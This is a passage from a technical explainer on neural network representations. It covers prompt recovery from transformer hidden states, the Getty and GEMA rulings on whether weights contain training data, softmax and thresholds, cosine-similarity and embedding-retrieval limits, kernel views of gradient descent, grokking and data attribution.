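Nikolaou and colleagues' proof considers the distance between the two hidden states as the weights vary. The functions inside the transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. They construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the distance can't be zero for all weights. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same hidden state. Gradient descent doesn't change this, because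 its steps don't flatten a region of weights that has volume into one that has none.

A small change to one weight can break an exact match. The toy classifier's weights cancel brightness perfectly, but if the first weight in the last hidden layer were 1.001 instead of 1, the representations of a photo's bright and ordinary prints would differ by 0.002.

Even so, the toy classifier would merge some inputs whatever its weights, because a layer with two units can't keep apart all the points in a three-dimensional space. This problem doesn't arise for prompts, because they form a finite list. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction between all possible input vectors, over which transformers aren't invertible, and real token sequences, over which they are.

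Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no two that matched. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

One method recovers prompts from a model's hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in the prompt. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so the method runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces that state. It then uses the tokens it has recovered to find each later token in the same way. For a prompt of 10 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,255, this takes at most about 1.3 million attempts, while the number of possible prompts has 52 digits. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered every test prompt exactly and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

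Recovering a prompt from the final hidden state alone is much harder. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

The theorem also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, and each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, so some prompts of that length must share a final hidden state, which can't then identify the exact prompt. Most possible prompts of that length are gibberish, so this is compatible with finding no matches in ordinary text.

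### Nothing lost, most of it ignored

A language model keeps all the irrelevant differences that a representation is supposed to discard, but two hidden states can differ by too little to matter. For the clear cat photo, the gap of 0.002 between the two prints changes the probability of "cat" by less than 0.02 percentage points. Someone with the exact activations and the weights could still tell which print the classifier had received.

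Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find a property of the prompt, the information is still there. This is true of exact hidden states, but it makes it a rather weak claim to say that a model encodes something. If the whole prompt can be recovered, so can every property of it, including how many times it contains the letter "e", whether or not the model uses that property.

Whether text can be recovered matters more for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text. They contrast this with a 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerns what remains of the training set.

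### Two courts on whether weights contain data

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers to the question of whether a model's weights contain its training data.

The London case, Getty Images v Stability AI, concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photos. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about copying during training after Stability's witnesses testified that the training took place outside the UK. It also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts. Getty still argued that the model was an infringing copy. The High Court disagreed on 4 November, and Wiggin (2025) quotes its finding that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". However, William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty had not claimed the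 model stored them. Getty had argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright, so the case was a poor test of how much the model had memorised.

Memorisation was the central issue when GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that simple requests for the lyrics produced large parts of them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models store statistical patterns rather than specific texts. On 11 November, the court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). According to PwC's *LG München*, the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and thought it irrelevant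 that the model held them only as probability values. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

Both courts could be right about the facts before them. The lyrics of hit songs appear on many websites, and models tend to keep repeated text, whereas a typical stock photo is one of millions. But the courts also disagreed about what counts as a copy. The High Court treated the weights as the product of learned patterns, while the Munich court held that weights count as a copy of any work that can be reproduced from them. Measuring memorised bits can't settle that disagreement, because weights can consist entirely of learned patterns and still let someone recover a song.

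The same Munich chamber ruled similarly in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and a style, but no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Any recognisable melody in the output would therefore have come from the model.

Both 2025 rulings are under appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed a Court of Appeal hearing in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as current on 23 November. OpenAI has also appealed, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists that case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court.

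## How is a new input scored?

A trained classifier processes a new photo much as it did the training photos, but without updating its weights. Its output layer turns the photo's representation into a score for each class.

### Logits and softmax

The score, or logit, for class i is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the photo's representation, wᵢ is the class vector and bᵢ is a bias, which is zero for every class in the toy classifier. The clear cat photo is at (1.5, 0.5), so its logit for dog is −1 × 1.5 + 1.73 × 0.5, or about −0.6. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

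pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the clear photo, the three exponentials are 20.09, 0.53 and 0.09. They add up to 20.71, so the probability of cat is 20.09/20.71, or 0.97.

| Photo | Quantity | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, (1.5, 0.5) | Logit | 3.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| | Probability | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Ambiguous, (0.5, 0.8) | Logit | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.9 |
| | Probability | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

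Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. The ambiguous photo's cat logit is 0.12 higher than its dog logit before rounding, so the classifier assigns cat e^0.12, or about 1.12, times the probability of dog. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the differences would stay the same.

### Alignment with the class vectors

The score depends only on how far the new photo's representation extends along each class vector. The training photos shaped the weights, but the calculation doesn't compare the new photo with them.

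Suppose another photo lands at (3, 1), in the same direction as the clear cat photo but twice as far from the origin. Its logits are twice as large, so the probability of cat rises from 97% to 99.9%. But the photo is also twice as far from the average cat at (2, 0), at a distance of 1.41 instead of 0.71. A photo at (15, 5) would be unlike any cat in the training set, but the classifier would still give cat a probability of almost 100%.

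The probabilities also have to add up to one, so the classifier can't output "none of these". If a photo of a teapot lands at (1.5, 0.5), it gets the same 97% for cat as the clear cat photo. Engineers can add an "other" class, but the network learns that class only from the examples they put in the training set.

### Who sets the threshold

A classifier usually outputs the class with the highest probability, which is cat for both photos. The people who deploy it can instead require the probability to pass a threshold before the system acts.

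Suppose the toy classifier controls a cat flap, and letting in a dog is nine times as bad as shutting out a cat. If p is the probability that the animal is a cat, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) for opening the flap and p for keeping it shut. Opening has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.9, so the flap opens for the clear photo but not for the ambiguous one. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the flap would open for both.

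The training loss doesn't include how bad each kind of mistake is, so someone has to decide that. They can change the threshold later without retraining the network. The threshold calculation also assumes good calibration, meaning that about 90% of the photos given a 90% probability of cat are cats. Developers often try several thresholds on labelled photos from outside the training set and count both kinds of mistake. They can also set two thresholds and have a person check the photos that score between them.

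### Nearest neighbours and class averages

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new photo without an output layer. It stores the embeddings of labelled photos, finds the k closest to the new photo's embedding, and takes a vote among their labels. Suppose the three stored photos closest to the ambiguous photo are dogs at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 1.2) and a cat at (1.2, 0.3). They are 0.41, 0.50 and 0.86 away, so the vote is two to one for dog, although the output layer gives cat a slightly higher score.

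A prototype classifier stores only the average embedding of each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest to the input. The ambiguous photo is 1.70 from the average cat, 1.77 from the average dog and 2.94 from the average car, so the classifier chooses cat. It always agrees with the output layer here because the class vectors are equally long, as in neural collapse. If the dog vector were twice as long, the two methods could disagree. The ambiguous photo's logit for dog would be 1.77, higher than its logit for cat, but it would still be closer to the cat vector.

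Both methods make it easy to add a class. An engineer could average the embeddings of five rabbit photos and start recognising rabbits without changing any weights. This works only if the representation separates rabbits from cats, which training on cats, dogs and cars did not require.

### Next tokens and examples in the prompt

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary with the same dot product. With 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens, that takes about 524 million multiplications for each new token. The software then usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature and picks a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. A low temperature makes the leading token more likely. For the ambiguous photo, a temperature of 0.1 would raise the probability of cat from 51% to about 76%.

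Examples in the prompt can change the answer without changing the weights. After "sea: mer, cat: chat, dog:", a capable model gives a high probability to "chien". With "dog:" alone, it might continue with a definition. The examples change the hidden state at the last position, which increases its dot product with the vector for "chien".

The examples affect that state through attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions:

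output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ/√d)

The model uses fixed weights to compute the vector q at the current position and the vectors kⱼ and vⱼ at position j. The number of entries in q is d.

Suppose a prompt labels "purrs" as A and "barks" as B, then asks for the label of "meows". If q · k/√d is 2 for the first example and 0 for the second, their attention shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If the v vectors carry the labels, this step adds mostly A to the hidden state. If the two labels were swapped, the same model weights would add mostly B. This works like a nearest-neighbour vote in which closer examples count for more. Real models combine many such steps over many layers, so this example is only a sketch of how they learn from a prompt. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them.

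### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Recommendation and search systems often use the similarity between embeddings to estimate the similarity between the things they represent. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the cosine similarities between embeddings are arbitrary for some models.

They studied linear recommenders that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged. It can completely change how similar two items look, as in this example with two films:

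| Coordinate rescaled | User | Film A | Film B | Predicted scores | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| Second | (3, 10) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 4 and 2 | 0.98 |
| First | (30, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 4 and 2 | −0.98 |

The way training penalises large numbers determines whether this freedom remains. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, every rescaling gives an equally good solution. In one extreme case, a rescaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. If the penalty applies to the two matrices separately, as weight decay does, the similarities are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are also the most useful.

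They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and the similarities varied greatly between permitted rescalings. Their proofs cover only linear models, and they did not test deep networks, though they expect those to have similar or worse problems. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the information in a representation but can change its cosine similarities.

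Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) replies that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring angles. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, rescaling a coordinate generally isn't possible without changing those lengths. Contrastive models such as CLIP already train on unit-length vectors. Scaling the vectors to length 1 only after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already ignores length.

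This is a good answer for most real collections, although Bouhsine claims to prove more than is true. Scaled to length 1, the two films in the table are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A rescaling can move them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which keeps their lengths at 1 but changes their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5. A third film at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling, and a large catalogue almost always contains enough different items to do the same.

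Even a unique similarity score may not match people's judgements. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT, an early language model, understated how similar frequent words were. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given model. Engineers also shouldn't reuse a threshold such as 0.8 across embedding models, since the same score can mean different things in each.

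### How many sets of documents can a search return?

In embedding search, an encoder turns every document into a vector in advance. When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's. Even with perfect training, the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents the system can return, whatever the query.

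Suppose four documents have unit vectors in two dimensions, pointing north, east, south and west. A query's top two results can be north and east, but never north and south, because raising one's score lowers the other's. Only four of the six pairs are possible. Moving the vectors around the circle doesn't help, since the top two are always next to each other. In three dimensions, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, which makes all six pairs possible.

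Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a general limit. Suppose every set of k documents out of n has a query that returns it, and each document in the set outscores all the others by at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets and d is the number of dimensions. The proof is short. Queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside one of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives the limit.

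For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a minimum of 52 dimensions for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. But no number of dimensions can achieve that gap for sets of 100. In a later version of their work on this problem, Wang, Yin and colleagues show that the largest possible gap for sets of k documents is about 1/√k, which is 0.1 when k is 100. A system that must be able to return every set of 100 therefore has to accept smaller gaps, which leave less room for noise and rounding.

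### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short documents that list what people like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Each query has two right answers, and the queries cover nearly all the pairs that 46 of the documents can form.

Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, was almost perfect, but its advantage depended on exact wording. Replacing the items in a 46-document version of the test with synonyms lowered BM25's score by more than 89% and one embedding model's by 38.9%.

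Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when the prompt contained the 46 documents. The top two results from the best embedding model included fewer than 60% of the right documents. The language model could compare each query with the full text, while the embedding models had to compress each document before receiving any query.

A lack of dimensions can't be the main reason for these failures. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models they tested had 1,024 to 4,096. They acknowledge that this suggests the models have other weaknesses.

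*ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that vectors with 2k dimensions can be arranged so that every set of up to k documents is returned by some query, however many documents there are. Four dimensions are therefore enough for pairs, or five with cosine similarity. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller and colleagues, 2025) had estimated that with 1,024 dimensions, returning every pair would become impossible beyond about 4 million documents. It based this estimate on small collections, optimising the vectors directly, finding the size at which this stopped working, and extrapolating. Since the proof shows that suitable vectors exist, the estimate reflects where the optimiser fails to find them.

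The proof has little direct practical use, because it allows gaps between scores to be tiny. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues calculated a guaranteed margin for a similar construction with 2k + 1 dimensions in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026). For pairs from 50,000 documents, their formula gives about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to preserve reliably. More usefully, they also proved that getting close to the largest possible margin takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), so each doubling of the collection adds only a fixed number of dimensions. This helps explain why vectors with about 1,000 dimensions can search very large collections.

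### Why trained encoders fall short

If suitable vectors exist, the difficulty must be in learning to produce them. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested this on 20 search datasets in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026). They kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to look for the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often retrieved less than 25%.

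The 95% is an upper bound that encoders may not reach, because it shows that a good query vector exists, not that any encoder could compute it from the query alone. Results on unseen queries are more informative. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions, two fine-tuned models found 96% and 98% of the right documents for their training queries, but only 15% and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues note that better training might narrow this gap.

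One artificial search task is provably hard for some methods to learn. The right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the whole answer. A small network could do this perfectly, but a method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many measurements to learn it. Gradient descent is such a method under some conditions. A method that examines individual examples can learn the task quickly, and real searches rarely depend on whether a count is odd, so the proof is weak evidence about ordinary search engines.

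LIMIT's documents may also be hard to retrieve because each lists nearly 50 likes. Suppose each like has a random unit vector in 1,024 dimensions, and a document's vector is the sum of 48 of them. A matching like adds 1 to the document's score, while the other likes add random noise. About 1 in 2,000 irrelevant documents would then outscore a relevant one, or roughly 25 out of 50,000. With 4,096 dimensions, practically none would, yet models with that many dimensions also failed, so noise is at most part of the explanation.

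*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to LIMIT's unusual documents and its notion of relevance. Fine-tuning helped their models considerably, whereas Weller and colleagues had raised the share of right documents in the top ten only from near zero to 2.8%. For training data, Weller and colleagues used likes that did not appear in the test, while S and colleagues split the dataset at random. Fine-tuning also lowered the score of S and colleagues' single-vector model on ordinary web searches by more than 40%.

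Models that store one vector per token do much better. For each query token, they take the largest dot product with any document token, then add up these maxima. A query about quokkas can therefore match the word "quokkas" directly, without the other 47 likes diluting it.

| Test on LIMIT | Results counted | One vector per document | One vector per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and colleagues, before fine-tuning | Top 10 | about 1% | 40% |
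| S and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Top 10 | about 40% | 98% |
| Wikum and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Top 2 | 7% | 99.8% |

For some other tasks, the size of a single vector does limit performance. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed ranking tasks for which a single vector must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while a set of vectors needs to grow only polynomially. On a benchmark based on these tasks, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved models with several vectors. The extra vectors require more storage and slow each comparison.

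## Is a prediction a comparison with the training examples?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new photo by looking up stored examples, whereas a trained network uses only its weights. But gradient descent built those weights from the training examples, so we can rewrite a prediction as a sum with one term per example. Domingos (2020) proved a general version of this in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. He concluded that deep networks in effect store their training examples and match new inputs against them, which is a stronger claim than his proof supports.

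### The linear case

A kernel machine has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the xᵢ are training inputs, the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the coefficients aᵢ and b are fixed after training. Each example raises or lowers the prediction by its coefficient times its similarity to the new input.

A linear model trained by gradient descent already has this form. Suppose f(x) = w · x, the weights start at (0, 0), and the training set is (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target −1. If the loss is half the squared error, each step adds η × (target − prediction) × xᵢ to the weights for each example. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the first example's errors are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and its steps add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. The second example's steps add up to −1, so the final weights are

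w = 1 × (1, 0) + (−1) × (0, 1) = (1, −1)

The input (3, 1) scores 3 − 1 = 2. Its dot products with the two training inputs are 3 and 1, so the weighted sum 1 × 3 + (−1) × 1 is also 2. To compute the score, we only need to keep either the weights or the training examples with their coefficients.

### The tangent kernel and the path kernel

For a network, the dot product of two inputs is no longer the right comparison, so Domingos compares gradients. Let ∇fₜ(x) list how fast the output for x changes with each weight at time t in training. The tangent kernel is

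Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇fₜ(x) · ∇fₜ(x′)

The dot product of the weight gradients ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) is large when a change of weights that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other. In the linear model, ∇f(x) is x, so this is the dot product of the inputs.

The theorem takes a few lines to derive. If the steps are tiny, the weights move at the rate

dw/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(t) ∇fₜ(xᵢ)

where ℓᵢ′(t) is how fast the loss on example i rises with the model's output for it. The output for a new input x therefore changes at the rate

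dfₜ(x)/dt = ∇fₜ(x) · dw/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the untrained model. The path kernel is the tangent kernel added up in the same way, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. Domingos divides each example's term by its path kernel and calls the result aᵢ, so the formula looks like a kernel machine with b = f₀(x).

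The gradient of a class score with respect to that class's vector is h(x), the representation at the last hidden layer, so the output layer contributes h(x) · h(x′) to the tangent kernel. This dot product is 1.15 for the clear cat photo and the ambiguous photo. The weights in earlier layers add further terms.

### Coefficients that change with the input

An ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every new input. In Domingos's formula, aᵢ is an average of −ℓᵢ′(t) over training, weighted by how similar example i was to x at each moment, so it depends on x. Domingos notes this, but it matters more than he allows, because almost any function fits the formula if the coefficients can depend on x. For example, we could set a₁ to f(x)/K(x, x₁) and all the other coefficients to zero. The tangent kernel can also be positive early in training and negative later, so an example's path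 kernel can be zero even if the example changed the prediction a lot.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, say the dependence on x is hard to interpret and prefer to leave the formula as an integral. At each moment in training, the coefficients −ℓᵢ′(t) are the same for every x, so the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is the accumulated result of many kernel machines with different kernels.

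### A kernel shaped by training

Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on whether deep learning discovers new representations. In his view, gradient descent only selects from predefined features, namely the gradients of a function the engineers chose.

But the gradients depend on the weights, which training changes. Take a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v(u · x), where x has two coordinates. Its tangent kernel is

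K(x, x′) = (u · x)(u · x′) + v² (x · x′)

If training starts at v = 0.1 and u = (0, 0), the kernel is 0.01 times the ordinary dot product, so both coordinates count equally. Training on (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with target 1, brings the weights near v = 1 and u = (1, 0), because only the first coordinate is useful. The kernel is then about 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, in which the first coordinate counts twice as much as the second. The kernel has changed because the network has learned which differences between inputs matter.

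In lazy training, the kernel barely changes and Domingos's description is roughly right. Most practical networks don't train this way. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, point out that the best networks outperform kernel machines built from random networks by a wide margin, which suggests that the kernel changes substantially during training. The architecture does limit which gradients are possible, but it also limits which hidden features are possible, and that is no reason to think that networks don't learn features.

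### Exact versions for real training

The original theorem assumes infinitely small steps. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for ordinary steps, whose error grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. Their first experiment used 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, which makes that sum equal to 1, so the error bound alone doesn't guarantee a good approximation.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues removed the error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023). For each training step, they keep the training examples' gradients fixed and average the new input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The sum over all steps then equals the network's output exactly. This requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's initial weights to zero.

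In general, this gives one kernel machine per training step. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Bell and colleagues combine these machines into one with fixed coefficients. They treat the log-probabilities as the model's output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's log-probability is always −1. This answers the objection about coefficients, but it does so by moving the model's errors, which change during training, into the kernel.

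Guo and colleagues extended the theorem to random batches and to Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models. Their result describes the expected output over random batches rather than the output of one model. It leaves a remainder proportional to the learning rate and requires smooth functions, which excludes max(0, x).

These results do not mean that a network compares a new input with its training examples when it predicts. The sum describes how training produced the weights, but the network uses only the weights and does not store the terms of the sum. For the 2012 ImageNet network, which had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training photos, storing every photo's gradient at a single training step would take 72 trillion numbers.

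### Can a sum over examples be a rule?

If networks only compared new inputs with old ones, we might expect them to do well near their training examples and badly elsewhere. Courtois and colleagues take this view, and some of their evidence fits it. They trained an image network to fill in shapes, using 10,000 outlines. It was almost perfect on similar shapes but failed on a much more intricate one.

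Other experiments in the same paper suggest the opposite. One network was trained to fill in the stretches between pairs of marks in sequences of 128 positions with ten marks. With a suitable design, it also worked almost perfectly on sequences with twenty marks, although small changes to the design stopped it from finding the rule. Another network, trained on 1,024 sequences to decide whether the middle of a sequence lay between two marks, classified all 2,016 possible sequences correctly. Its tangent kernel gave the highest similarity to sequences that shared exactly one mark, which revealed little about how the network separated the classes.

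Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a clear example of a learned rule in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830.

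The network places each number n on circles, at the angle 2πkn/113 for several values of k. To add two numbers, it adds their angles using the standard trigonometric identities. It then scores each possible answer c by

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

with a weight for each k. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, the bracket is 113, so every cosine is 1. The main network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

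Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any of the five waves from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. This is strong evidence that the network uses the rule as well as encoding it, though other networks can learn a different rule. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes transformers that solve the same task with either a "Clock" algorithm, similar to this one, or a less familiar "Pizza" algorithm.

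### Memorising first, generalising later

Early in training, before it had learned the rule, the network got all the training pairs right but still failed on unseen pairs. It improved on those only after thousands more epochs (passes through the training set). Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

| Epochs | Phase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss fell, without help from the five waves |
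| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | The network came to rely on the waves for the training pairs, but test loss stayed high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The memorised solution faded and test loss suddenly dropped |

Nanda and colleagues detected the middle phase by removing the five waves from the scores at different points in training. As training went on, the removal hurt performance on the training pairs more and more, even though overall performance looked unchanged. The rule was therefore forming long before it showed in test accuracy.

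Weight decay seems to drive the change, because the rule fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does. With this little data, the networks generalised only with weight decay or some other regularisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work that treats grokking as a competition between the rule and memorisation. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples.

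In principle, a sum over training examples can describe this network both at epoch 1,400, when it fails on unseen pairs, and at epoch 14,000, when it gets nearly all of them right. The existence of such a sum therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorised its data or learned a rule. The difference lies in which examples the network treats as similar. The pairs (55, 70) and (54, 71) look close to (55, 71), but their answer is 12, not 13. To generalise, a network has to learn that (54, 72), whose answer is also 13, is more relevant.

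The sum also omits the effect of weight decay. Domingos notes that a penalty on the weights adds a term to b, so its effect can't be attributed to any training example. In this network, weight decay helped determine whether the network generalised at all.

### From contribution to influence

The terms of the sum measure what each example contributed to the actual training run. People who ask which examples caused a prediction usually want to know what the model would have predicted without them, and the answer to that question can be very different.

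Suppose the linear training set contains (1, 0) twice. Each copy now has a coefficient of 0.5 and contributes 1.5 to the score of (3, 1). If we delete one copy and retrain, the score is still 2, because the remaining copy's coefficient rises to 1. If we delete both and retrain, the score falls to −1.

Data attribution is the attempt to estimate such effects without retraining for every possible deletion. The classic tool is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. If training has reached a minimum, the effect of removing example i from n examples on the loss for a query q is approximately

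change in loss = (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ)

The gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Like the tangent kernel, this formula compares gradients, but H⁻¹ also accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights.

For example, suppose a model learns a single number, the average of ten targets, which is 2. If one target is 3, the same method estimates that removing it would lower the model's prediction by 0.1. The true change is 0.11.

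The estimate can also miss an example's influence completely. The original linear model fits both its examples perfectly, so their gradients are zero and the formula gives each an influence of zero. But if we retrain from the same starting point without (1, 0), the score of (3, 1) falls from 2 to −1. The formula extrapolates from the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the loss, which is zero here because the model still learns to fit the example perfectly.

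### Approximations for large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so all practical methods for large models approximate it or avoid it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare several:

- Grad-Dot leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients.
- EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer.
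- TRAK compresses the gradients before comparing them, and uses a different approximation of the Hessian.
- TracIn adds up gradient comparisons from several points in training, much like the sum in Domingos's theorem.

These shortcuts are not always reliable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that in language models, the estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of deleting or reweighting the data.

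### Checking by retraining

The direct test is to remove the chosen examples, train again and see what changes. But two training runs on the same data give different models, because the starting weights and the order of examples are random. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) keeps both fixed, so that any difference comes from the data.

The method calculates how the final output changes with the weight of each training example by differentiating through the entire training run. Its predictions were tested against actual retraining with a random 1% of the data removed. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing.

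This is a big improvement, and it shows that much of the earlier error came from the approximations. But MAGIC needs the complete training recipe, which often has to be altered so that the result changes smoothly with the data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation covers every possible subset of the training data and takes an amount of computation comparable to training the model. Each query needs its own calculation, however, so explaining many answers from a large model would take a great deal of computation. MAGIC also extrapolates from tiny changes, so it would still miss the effect in the linear example. Random deletions barely test this weakness because they rarely remove every example that supports a prediction.

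Retraining from scratch takes too much compute for most language models, even as a check. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) mainly uses a test that needs less compute, the tail-patch score, which measures how much extra training on the selected examples raises the probability of the model's output. An example can score high even if the model would have given the same output without it.

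### How well attribution finds known sources

Yu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by teaching the language model Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They knew which documents taught each fact, so they could count how many of those documents each method ranked at the top.

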